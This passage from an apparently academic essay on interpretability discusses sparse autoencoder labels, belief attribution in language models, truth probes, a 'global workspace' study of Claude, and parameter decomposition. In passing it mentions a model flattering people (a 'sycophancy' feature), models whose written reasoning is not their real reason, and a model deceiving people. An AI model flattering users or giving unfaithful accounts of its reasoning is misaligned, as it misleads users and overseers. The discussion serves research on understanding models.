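Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It broke an entry for Einstein into pieces with labels such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The pieces were similar to entries in smaller dictionaries. So some entries in larger dictionaries are combinations, and making a dictionary larger doesn't simply bring it closer to indivisible units.

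### Why the penalty favours combinations

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six dictionary entries are enough to cover them, but a larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The loss formula shows why training might produce the nine.

Suppose the network represents blue and square along two perpendicular directions, so that its activation for a blue square is (1, 1). If the dictionary has separate entries for blue and square, each has an activation of 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single entry for blue squares has the direction (0.71, 0.71), since every direction must have length one. Its activation is 1.41, so it gives the same perfect reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room for this entry, training will therefore favour "blue square", even though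 the network represents colour and shape separately.

The label "blue square" is true in the sense that the entry is active only on blue squares. But it also suggests that the network treats blue squares as a unit, which is false in this example. An intervention shows the difference. Suppose a third perpendicular direction represents triangles, so the activation for a blue triangle is (1, 0, 1). If we remove its component along the direction for blue squares, we get (0.5, −0.5, 1). The triangle has lost half its blueness, which we wouldn't expect from the label.

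The same reasoning doesn't show that "Einstein" is a misleading label. We built the coloured shapes, so we know which properties the network stores separately. The Einstein direction can be close to a sum of other directions and still have its own use, if later layers respond to it differently from how they respond to German scientists in general. Decomposing the dictionary doesn't tell us whether they do, so researchers would have to check how later layers use the direction.

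The penalty can also stop an accurately labelled entry from activating on some inputs that fit its label. Barez and colleagues describe an example from Chanin and colleagues (2025), in which an entry for words starting with S does not activate on "short". A more specific entry for "short" has absorbed part of the general entry's direction, so activating both would increase the penalty and add little. A probe can still find the first letter of "short" in the model's activations, so the failure is in the autoencoder rather than the model. When someone uses an entry to claim that a model has misrepresented something, the error may likewise be in the autoencoder.

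### Different seeds and random networks

A sparse autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If its dictionary recovered units already in the model, changing the seed should make little difference. Barez and colleagues, drawing on research by Paulo and Belrose, report that often fewer than half of the entries stay the same when only the seed changes. Entries that are frequently active and have a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare or specialised ones vary much more. Broad groups of related entries may also be more stable than their individual members.

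An unstable entry can still have an accurate label. If it is active on recipes for fish soup, the label "fish soup" correctly describes what activates it. Instability undermines the further claim that the model has a unit for fish soup, because another run might have covered the same recipes with separate entries for fish and for soup. Stability is also weaker evidence for such a unit than it may seem, since every run uses the same sparsity penalty. If the penalty favours "blue square", that entry could appear with every seed.

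There is a mathematical reason to expect some instability. Suppose the model's activations are sums of a few directions from some true dictionary. In the classical theory, training can recover this dictionary if the directions are far enough from parallel. When many are similar, different combinations can produce the same activations, and a good reconstruction doesn't show which is correct. Barez and colleagues think this situation is probably unavoidable in large language models. Some researchers have begun to retrain the language model together with its autoencoder and force the directions apart. This makes the decomposition easier to recover, but partly by changing the model they wanted to explain.

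A concept label can correctly describe the text that activates an autoencoder entry without describing anything the network has learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random, untrained weights, and automatic labelling gave the resulting entries scores similar to those for trained models. This can happen because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to "coffee" or to "coff".

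A high score from the labelling procedure is therefore poor evidence that training gave a model a concept. Trained models may still have concepts, and the Golden Gate entry need not be an accident of the method. An untrained model has no useful behaviour to steer, so steering couldn't make it recommend coffee instead of a margarita. The comparison with random networks casts much more doubt on labels based only on activating text than on labels that also predict effects on the output.

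### The strong feature hypothesis

Few dispute that language models represent some properties along directions. The strong feature hypothesis goes much further, holding that everything a model computes with is such a direction, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand by itself. If this is true, a large enough dictionary with correct labels would completely describe the model, and we could check the model for danger by going through its entries.

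Perhaps few researchers would explicitly endorse all of this, but some of their methods depend on it. Researchers assume that the right dictionary entries would have clear labels when they judge a dictionary by the proportion of its entries that do, or when they respond to an incomplete dictionary by training a larger one.

It is hard to decide which meanings count as single. Greyhounds and poodles might need their own entries in the dictionary, for example, and "dog" might then be a combination of entries. Making the dictionary larger doesn't settle this. Leo Gao, who trained sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, has pointed out that an autoencoder with no limit on size could give every example its own entry. Each entry would then have a perfect label, but none would capture a pattern shared by several examples.

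The hypothesis also assumes that every part of a computation corresponds to something people can recognise in the text. Many computer programs use a counter to track how often they have repeated a step, but the counter needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model has similar variables, the labelling procedure will look for a common topic in the passages that activate them, and may find a misleading one. To understand such a variable, researchers would first have to understand the computation it belongs to.

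A model may also need more than one direction to represent some properties. Engels and colleagues (2024), cited by Leask and colleagues, studied a group of entries in GPT-2 that respond to the days of the week. Their combined activity arranges the days in a circle. Labels for the individual days could all be correct and still omit this circular order, in which Sunday is next to Monday. As with the circles in the addition networks, the important structure is in how the directions relate to each other.

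Finally, a label can postpone an explanation. If someone asks how a model recognises Arabic and we reply that it has a feature labelled "Arabic", they learn where to find the result and what to change to get different behaviour, but not how the model reaches the result. A feature that only detects the Arabic alphabet works very differently from one that is sensitive to grammar, yet both could have that label. If we explain how the model recognises Arabic by pointing to a feature that recognises Arabic, we still have to explain how the feature does it.

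A defender can drop the claim that every entry must be understandable and keep the claim that models compute with directions. This weaker view is more plausible, but it gives up the reason for expecting a complete list of labels to be a complete explanation. Individual labels can still be useful, as the coffee entry in layer 18 was. But some important parts of the model may have no entry, if the model carries out a task without any separate state that represents it.

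### Whether there is one true decomposition

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits their task. Williams and colleagues go further and question the assumption that a network has one correct set of features, which is what makes feature splitting look like a failure. They hold that no level of description is uniquely the mechanism. If that is right, there may also be no uniquely correct set of parts, such as the "true" features that interpretability researchers often say they want to find.

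Their alternative is explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding something often requires several models that divide it in different ways for different purposes. On this view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A dictionary with one entry for San Francisco may be best for detecting that a conversation is about the city, while one with eleven entries may be best for distinguishing its neighbourhoods.

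This is convincing about size, but it doesn't make every label acceptable for some purpose. Our purposes help us choose a dictionary, but they don't determine what activates its entries. Once we have chosen one, "references to coffee" is still the wrong label for an entry that responds equally to coffins, and no sensible purpose would justify labeling an entry "climate change" if it is active on almost every token. Pluralists can reject both labels without appealing to a true decomposition, because both lead to false predictions.

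"Blue square" is a better test of pluralism, because the label accurately describes when the entry is active. A pluralist may recommend the dictionary of nine combinations to someone who only wants a short record of which shapes appeared. But using that dictionary, we would wrongly predict what happens to blue triangles when we intervene, which we can predict correctly with the dictionary of six colours and shapes. If one decomposition makes better predictions for nearly every purpose, it is hard to see what a pluralist gains by denying that it is closer to how the network works.

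We also shouldn't assume that two rival explanations are both correct just because both are useful. Barez and colleagues give an example from small networks trained on group operations, such as modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained how the networks solve these tasks, and Stander and colleagues (2024) offered a different explanation. Wu and colleagues (2025) then argued that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that covered them. If researchers had accepted both explanations as suited to different purposes, they might not have looked for what each had missed.

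Pluralists are right that one dictionary can have a single entry for San Francisco and another can have eleven without either being wrong. Williams and colleagues themselves want to separate real obstacles from problems that an explanatory scheme creates. To do that, researchers have to find out in each case whether two dictionaries describe the same facts at different scales, as the San Francisco dictionaries do, or conflict about the model, as the six-entry and nine-entry dictionaries do about blue triangles.

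### Human concepts and machine concepts

A label can predict an entry's behaviour without showing that the model has the human concept it names. Freiesleben's two conditions are meant to help determine whether it does. In his example, part of a network represents addition if it is active each time the network adds, and if removing it stops the network from solving sums it could solve before.

The conditions are useful but too weak. The entry for "coff" is active on every occurrence of the word "coffee", and steering against it would presumably make the word less common. An entry that is active on nearly everything will be active on nearly every mention of climate change. We also need the entry to stay inactive, or have little effect, when the concept is absent. Barez and colleagues include a similar condition, which they call specificity, along with tests of whether an entry is necessary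 for a concept and whether activating it is enough.

The coffee entry in layer 18 does fairly well on this stricter test, although it overlaps with four others. But Freiesleben warns that people want to believe networks work with neat, logical concepts, and will notice the examples that fit. He thinks networks learn both human and non-human concepts. Part of his evidence is adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that hardly affect people but cause a network to make a mistake. The network must be using some pattern that people ignore, and nobody yet knows whether people could come to understand such patterns.

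The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz argue, more positively, that when a model forms a feature, it connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, and that this amounts to a kind of conceptual understanding. For example, the Golden Gate entry responded to the bridge's name in several languages and to photographs of it, though the names and photographs have no letters or pixels in common. Templeton and colleagues also found an entry that was active both on code with security flaws and on general discussions of such flaws. By contrast, the entry for "coff" connects coffee with coffins only because they are spelled alike, so under this account it rightly does not count as conceptual understanding.

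The instability of dictionaries damages this argument less than it seems to. If the model responds in the same way to the word "bridge" and to a photograph of one, the connection is in the model, whether an autoencoder describes it with one entry or five. But this means we can't count a model's concepts by counting entries. A single stable entry also doesn't show how much of the human concept the model has. People who have the concept of coffee, for example, know that it is a drink and that it may keep them awake, and they can use one fact to work out another.

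There is some evidence that entries take part in this kind of reasoning. When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, entries for Bryant, California, capitals and Los Angeles were all active. Ronge and colleagues object that this shows only that the entries were active together, not how they interacted to produce an answer. They also note that Templeton and colleagues found only a few cases with steps this easy to interpret.

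If many of a model's categories don't match ours, the problem may be our vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts instead of forcing them into the nearest familiar term. The feature labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" might need such a word. Its category seems to be something like *what someone drinks, when the sentence says that they drink it*, for which English has no word. The feature isn't about wine or coffee, since it doesn't activate on "coffee" alone but does activate on poison.

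A new word would at least keep people from assuming that everything they know about drinks applies to the entry. It wouldn't reduce the entry's content to mechanism, since it would still describe what the entry responds to, not how the model computes that response. A new word could also make an entry seem real even if it disappears when someone retrains the autoencoder with a different random seed, so new words need the same tests as old ones. People who have learned the word from examples should be able to predict whether the entry will respond to "a cup of sand", and what the model will write if someone increases the entry's activation.

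## Attributing beliefs and meanings to a language model

Even an accurate list of the concepts active in a language model would leave out most of what we mention when we explain a person's behavior. We might say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude (believing, wanting, intending) towards a proposition, which can be true or false. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers also explain AI systems in terms of these attitudes, a project he calls propositional interpretability.

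### A log of thoughts

Chalmers calls the long-term goal "thought logging". A second system would use the computational facts about a model, and any relevant facts about its surroundings, to list the model's attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess-playing system has four entries: the system has the goal of winning, judges with a credence (degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to f8, then has the goal of moving the queen there, and makes the move.

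A complete log might never end, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only attitudes that are active at the time, which a network would encode in its activations. This would leave out stored beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A network would encode stored beliefs in its weights.

A list of active concepts is much less informative. We can't tell who bit whom from "dog", "bites" and "man". In Chalmers's example, "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even a whole proposition isn't enough to attribute a belief, because a model that represents an earthquake as having happened might believe this, want it or merely suppose it. Some autoencoder entries may not stand for concepts the model is using. One entry labelled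 "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters people, but one can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy.

To attribute attitudes to a model, researchers need some basis other than the model's own account of its reasoning. That account would be the easiest log to obtain, since many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that the reasons in these accounts are often not the real ones.

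### Two ways to ground an attitude

Representationalists look for an internal state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can affect behaviour, and plays the role of the attitude being attributed (Friedman and Duede, 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*). On this view, the chess log is correct only if the system has a state that has the content *I will win if I move the queen to f8* and functions as a judgement.

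Interpretationists start from the system as a whole and hold that it has whatever attitudes make the best sense of what it does. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how we could work out what someone believes, wants and means from behaviour alone, and Daniel Dennett later developed a similar approach. David Lewis allowed more evidence than behaviour. He imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including facts about his brain, and have to work out his attitudes from them.

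Interpretationists don't need to reduce each belief to a state of its own. In an unfinished draft, *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov recalls that around 1990 some philosophers argued that if the mind is a neural network, we should stop explaining what people do by their beliefs, because nothing in a network corresponds neatly to a single belief. But an interpretationist can accept that no part of Karl's brain is his belief that it is raining and still hold that the facts about Karl as a whole determine whether he believes it.

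However, behaviour usually fits more than one interpretation. The queen move makes sense if the system wants to win and believes that the move wins, but also if it wants to lose and believes that the move loses. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we should assume that most of the system's beliefs are true, which favours the first interpretation if the move does win. A representationalist will ask why a rule for interpreters should be a guide to what is in the system. Interpretationists can answer that there is no fact about what the system believes or wants beyond what such interpretation gives, much as a thin realist would say about content.

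Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that language models provide enough behaviour for this method. With people, we can use money to find out what they believe. Suppose we ask someone how likely a statement is, and she answers *x*. We pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is *p*, she expects to receive

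*p*(1 − (1 − *x*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²) = 1 − *p* + 2*px* − *x*²

Her expected payment is highest when *x* = *p*, so she does best by reporting her real credence. If that is 0.8, she expects 84 cents for saying 0.8 and only 80 cents for saying 1. A language model can't collect the money and may not care about it, but researchers can record and change anything inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking there. Their point about scarce behaviour is weaker for models used as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

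### Propositions or loose concepts

Tsvetkov doubts that the internal evidence so far shows that networks represent propositions. A probe combines numbers from many parts of a layer, so it might be assembling a proposition from concepts that the network keeps separate. Philosophers call joining concepts into one structured content "binding". If the probe does the binding, the activations would contain enough information to determine whether the proposition is true, but the network wouldn't represent the proposition. Chalmers gives Othello-GPT's board states as an example of attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that there is a black disc on E4. Tsvetkov replies that the network may encode a square's location separately from the other facts about it.

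The interventions on Othello-GPT are evidence against the view that the network keeps locations and colours apart. When researchers changed the network's internal state for one square, its predictions changed to fit a board that differed only in that square. If locations and colours were kept apart, nothing would link the new colour to the right square.

Still, the state for D5 needn't have one part for the square and another for the disc's owner, as the sentence "D5 is mine" does. A board with 64 squares and three conditions per square requires only 192 states, and the network could have a separate direction for each. Tsvetkov assumes for simplicity that propositions are made of concepts. Chalmers also allows contents without that structure, such as those of a map, and Othello-GPT's board seems to fit this description better.

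Language contains far too many possible propositions for each to have its own direction. Chalmers describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues (2024) that addresses this, using short texts about where people live. One probe identifies the names in a text, another identifies the countries, and a third, the binding probe, pairs each name with its country. If a text places Greg in Italy and Carla in Japan, a list of the four concepts doesn't show who lives where. The binding probe can pair them correctly because the activations for a name and its country have matching values in one part of the activation space.

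Those matching values are in the model before anyone trains a probe, which is some evidence that the model does the binding itself. But the method covers only the kinds of proposition researchers have chosen in advance. Tsvetkov expects better techniques to help with binding, but is more pessimistic about deciding which attitude a state counts as and limiting the number of rival interpretations.

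### Four conditions for belief

Researchers might find a state in a language model that seems to mark sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about subjects on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the state is logically consistent, works for combinations of sentences, and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
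- Uniformity: researchers can read the state in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or anything else.
- Use: the model uses the state to produce its output, in the way that a belief should be used.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects truth, because researchers have to measure accuracy on sentences whose truth is well established. Most such sentences are also widely believed and easy to check online, so the probe might be detecting one of those properties instead. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe might be about as coherent as one that tracks truth.

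An experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), which Chalmers discusses, shows why coherence matters. They located the activations most responsible for a model completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered the model so that it produced "Rome" instead. The altered model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce the Eiffel Tower's name. Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences, so the researchers had changed something narrower than a belief.

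The four conditions don't reduce belief to mechanism, since the condition of use already mentions the role of a belief. A reductionist could try to describe that role by its causes and effects, but the effects of a belief depend on the system's goals. For example, knowing the truth helps both a model that is trying to inform people and one that is trying to deceive them, but the two models will write very different things.

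Uniformity is a different kind of condition, which Herrmann and Levinstein include largely because researchers couldn't do much with a state that they had to read differently for every topic. A deflationist will accept this reason, but a reductionist should object that convenience for researchers has no bearing on what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree with that objection. They say that a model that tracked the truth separately for each topic would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

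### Looking for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes were impressively accurate, but none of the statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann added some that did, such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as guessing. Giving the probes some training on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem, so whatever they had found did not meet the condition of coherence.

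Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in models' activations that separates true statements from false ones, and tested whether models use it. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, and shifted its activations along the direction from true towards false. According to Friedman and Duede, such interventions can change whether a model treats a statement as true. This is evidence that models use the direction, but only in the narrow task of labelling statements true or false. People's beliefs also affect what they do when nobody asks them for such labels. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on use unclear. It was also in doubt whether models represent truth in a uniform way, because the direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

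Bürger and colleagues, whose later work Friedman and Duede summarise, found two directions that may explain the difference. One is general, and the other depends on whether the statement is negated. In a simplified version, let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A statement's position is *t* along the general direction and *t* × *n* along the other.

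In affirmative statements *n* is always 1, so the two positions are identical and training on these statements alone doesn't favor either. If a probe adds the two positions, its score is 2*t* for affirmative statements, which classifies them perfectly, and 0 for negated ones, which is no better than chance. If it uses only the second direction, it gets every negated statement wrong. A probe also trained on negated statements can learn to use the general direction alone, which Bürger and colleagues found to work for new topics. This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since some of their probes were trained on negated sentences and still failed.

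Friedman and Duede think that a second direction, which a model might rarely use, would make its states quite unlike our beliefs. But nobody knows how human brains encode truth, and two systems could hold the same belief but encode it differently.

### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede mainly object that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, and stop accepting it when she goes home. Like a belief, her acceptance affects what she says and has to fit with the rest of her case.

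We tell belief and acceptance apart by changing the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have to observe models in many settings and should combine this with tools for looking inside them. They describe the approach as anti-reductionist and compare it to an argument by Krakauer and colleagues (2017) that neuroscientists need to study behaviour to understand the brain.

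Internal evidence could still help distinguish belief from acceptance. Researchers could tell a model that a mistake would have very serious consequences, give it no new evidence, and check whether its activations move along the truth direction. A large movement would suggest acceptance. But researchers would be relying on knowledge of how belief and acceptance differ in behaviour. Purely mechanistic claims depend on behaviour too, because researchers usually judge an intervention by what the network does afterwards.

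If this is right, representationalists and interpretationists will often need the same evidence. They still disagree about a system that behaves in every setting as if it believed something but has no internal state with that content. An interpretationist would say it has the belief, and a representationalist would say it doesn't.

### Meaning as inferential role

Some critics say that a language model has only processed text, so its words have no meaning for it and it can't have beliefs about spiders. One reply draws on inferential-role theories, according to which a word's meaning depends on the inferences people make with it and on how it interacts with other concepts. On this view, "spider" means *spider* in a model if the model goes from "tarantula" to "spider", from "spider" to "eight legs", and so on. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give a similar defense of meaning in language models.

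If they are right, we could explain what a model means by finding out how its states lead to one another. We wouldn't need to know whether anything connects the model to real spiders, or what training selected its states for, as some theories of content require. But we couldn't learn the meaning of one direction by looking only at the text that activates it, as automatic labelling does.

Inferentialism will attract reductionists if an inference is just one state causing another. But many such transitions aren't inferences. The word "salt" makes "pepper" more likely, but the fact that there is salt on the table doesn't imply that there is pepper. To separate inferences from mere associations, we need a standard for what follows from what, and explaining that standard in causal terms is as hard as explaining error. Some inferentialists, such as Robert Brandom, treat these standards as basic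 and don't try to reduce them to causes.

Inferential role may also leave out what a word refers to. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the seas looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. People there make the same everyday inferences with "water" as we do, but they refer to a different substance. The squares D5 and E4 in Othello are a smaller example, because rotating the board 180 degrees swaps them but preserves every relation between squares.

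Chalmers thinks researchers can often do without reference. He distinguishes narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states, from wide content, which also depends on its surroundings. A thought log could contain "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". That would probably be enough to predict what a model will write about water, though we would need to know where "here" is to check whether what it writes is true.

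### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report experiments that come close to testing inferential role. They looked inside several of Anthropic's Claude models for states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their method starts from an average derivative:

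*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)]

*h*(*l*, *t*) is the list of activations at layer *l* and position *t* in the text, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the list in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list would change the second. E is the average over many positions in a thousand texts. Averaging removes effects specific to one passage and leaves a general tendency to output the word.

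The model's own matrix *W* turns its final activations into a score for each token, so each row of *WJ*ₗ is a direction in layer *l* that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They define the J-space as all the activations one can make by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

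In one experiment, researchers gave a model several prompts about France, such as "the capital of France is", and swapped the J-lens direction for France with the one for China. The same swap made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. In the successful trials, a set of inferences changed with the direction, as an inferential-role theory would predict.

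The J-space also contains steps that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the J-lens found "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6. On 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, the replacement gave the expected answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

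### Where the word "workspace" comes from

The definition of the J-space uses only activations, derivatives and tokens, so it meets a reductionist's requirements. The term "workspace" comes from psychology and neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use.

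Gurnee and colleagues call a set of representations workspace-like if it has five properties that researchers associate with conscious access in people. The model can report these representations, bring them up when told to, reason with them and use them for many different tasks, but it doesn't need them for routine processing. So when they claim that the J-space is a workspace, they attribute a role borrowed from psychology to something they defined mechanistically. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

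In some cases, there is good evidence that a state inside a language model plays the role of a belief. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

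The comparison is weakest on routine or automatic processing. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't depend on the J-space, but this would make it trivially true that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. Without that definition, the results match human psychology only roughly. Suppressing the most active parts of the J-space badly damaged translation but had almost no effect on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which most people would find demanding. Anthropic says in its public summary that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", a psychological description that obscures these mixed results.

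Anthropic also published outside researchers' replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark. They note that loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers, and that the J-space has no neurons of its own. But they consider such details largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. A functionalist would agree, because functionalism defines a workspace by what it does.

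Patrick Butlin and colleagues think the job itself needs a more careful description. They find strong evidence that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but aren't yet convinced that these form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that determine what enters it and what happens next. The J-lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so it could pick out many influential states that have little else in common. The theory also says that the workspace connects separate modules, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that Claude has any.

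The borrowed theory did suggest a useful experiment. It predicts that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input for two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [blend]". In early layers the activations reflected the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the activations were close to those for one country or the other, and switched sharply as the blend changed. The researchers saw this without using the J-lens. We can describe the result without the word "workspace", though they might not have looked for it without the theory.

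The J-lens outputs lists of words rather than a thought log, but a word's effects sometimes suggest what attitude it belongs to. In one test, a model read a history of choices between options A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case, and exchanging them reversed the model's next choice. Since "switch" led the model to switch, it is reasonable to log it as something like an intention.

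We still can't tell from the lists who bit whom. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a model's real workspace might contain one representation for a dog that does something and another for a dog that something happens to. The J-lens could miss this difference because it has one direction for each token. If researchers found two such representations, they could test them by giving a model a story in which a dog bites a man and asking who needs a bandage. Swapping the two roles in the model's representations should change the answer from the man to the dog.

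## Explaining a network by its weights, without features

To test whether Claude has different states for a dog that bites and a dog that is bitten, researchers have to describe each state by what it is about. Eliminativists think a finished explanation of the model would need no such descriptions. They have two well-known arguments, one about what causes behaviour and one about what information is. Since 2025, researchers have had a way to break a network into parts without first asking what anything in it represents, so we can compare these arguments with actual explanations.

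### Stich on form

In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stephen Stich argued that psychologists should describe mental states by their form and their causes and effects, and leave out what they are about. A calculator adds because of the form of its signals, which would have the same effects whether the numbers stood for prices or for nothing. If minds work this way, content makes no difference to what people do. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can naturalise content, so Stich and Laurence's later objections to another argument for eliminativism don't affect it.

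Stich also thought that content is too coarse for psychology. He described Mrs T, an elderly woman with a failing memory who could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated but no longer knew whether he was dead. It is unclear whether she believed that he was assassinated. On Stich's view, psychologists needn't decide, because they can say which internal state she had kept and which of its usual connections she had lost. We could give the same kind of description of the edited model that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome for some prompts but not others.

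Defenders of content reply that descriptions of form miss generalisations. If we trained Othello-GPT again from a different random start, the direction for D5 would almost certainly be different, but changing the network's state for D5 should still make its predictions fit a board with a different disc there. Stich can answer that both networks have the same pattern of causes and effects between the same input and output tokens, and that this pattern is itself formal. That answer works for two versions of Othello-GPT, but not if the second network receives photographs of the board and controls a robot arm, because the networks then have no inputs or outputs in common. We could still predict that each will misjudge the same moves if we alter its state for D5, and the two states are connected by their relation to that square.

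Stich's proposal is also harder to apply to a trained network than to a calculator. Engineers decide which voltages in a calculator count as a 1, but nobody decides which activations in a network count as the same symbol, and two different inputs rarely produce identical activations. Researchers usually group activations by what they respond to. That grouping depends on what the activations are about, so an eliminativist needs another way to identify the network's parts.

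### Hutto and Myin on information

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Myin give a general form of the argument that Segundo-Ortin and Hutto applied to place cells. Information in the sense that physical scientists can measure is only correlation, and Hutto and Myin hold that no amount of correlation is enough for content, which can be accurate or inaccurate. They call the task of getting from correlation to content the hard problem of content. They accept that people's statements have content, and think it comes from shared practices, above all language, in which people correct one another.

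Millikan, Dretske and Shea can accept the point about correlation, because their theories also appeal to what the system evolved or learned to do. Even if each of these ingredients lacks content on its own, the combination may have it.

Hutto and Myin answer that selection can direct an animal's response at certain things without settling how the animal represents them. This is a real difficulty, and the same indeterminacy problem arose for the empty square A4 in Othello. But a frog's state could have a content less definite than any English word and still be wrong when the frog snaps at a lead pellet. To conclude that indefinite content is no content, Hutto and Myin seem to need the premise that all content is as precise as a sentence's, which their opponents have no reason to accept.

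### Taking the weights apart

Even if one of these arguments succeeded, eliminativists would still need a better explanation of what networks do. The closest thing to one is parameter decomposition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to avoid problems with sparse autoencoders, such as feature splitting. The method is similar in spirit to eliminativism, though they weren't defending that view. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes its aim as recovering the algorithms that networks implement, "rather than annotating their internal representations".

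A network's weights determine how it processes every input, and its activations are the results of that processing. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms because training works by changing them. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues think we could remove just this fact by subtracting a single list of numbers, one for each weight in the network. They call such a list a parameter component. After the subtraction, the network should fail on inputs that require the fact and behave as before on all others.

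Their method adjusts a set of components to reduce three losses. Call the network's weights θ and the components *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on.

- Faithfulness: the mean squared difference between θ and Σ*P*ᵢ. The components have to add up to the weights the network really has.
- Minimality: *D*(*f*(*x*; θ), *f*(*x*; κ)). For each input *x*, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the *k* highest and adds them to get κ. *D* measures how far the output changes when the network runs on κ alone.
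- Simplicity: Σ|λ|ᵖ over the components in use. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which responds to its input along one direction and adds to the output along one direction. The λs are the strengths of these rank-one matrices.

The power *p* is between 0 and 1, which favours a few strong rank-one matrices over many weak ones. With *p* = 0.5, the penalty is 1 for one matrix of strength 1, but 1.41 for two of strength 0.5. Without the simplicity loss, the method could present the entire network as one component, which would be perfectly faithful and never need more than one component per input, but would explain nothing.

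### Five inputs and two neurons

Braun and colleagues first tried the method on a toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues. The network squeezes several numbers through a smaller layer and then restores them:

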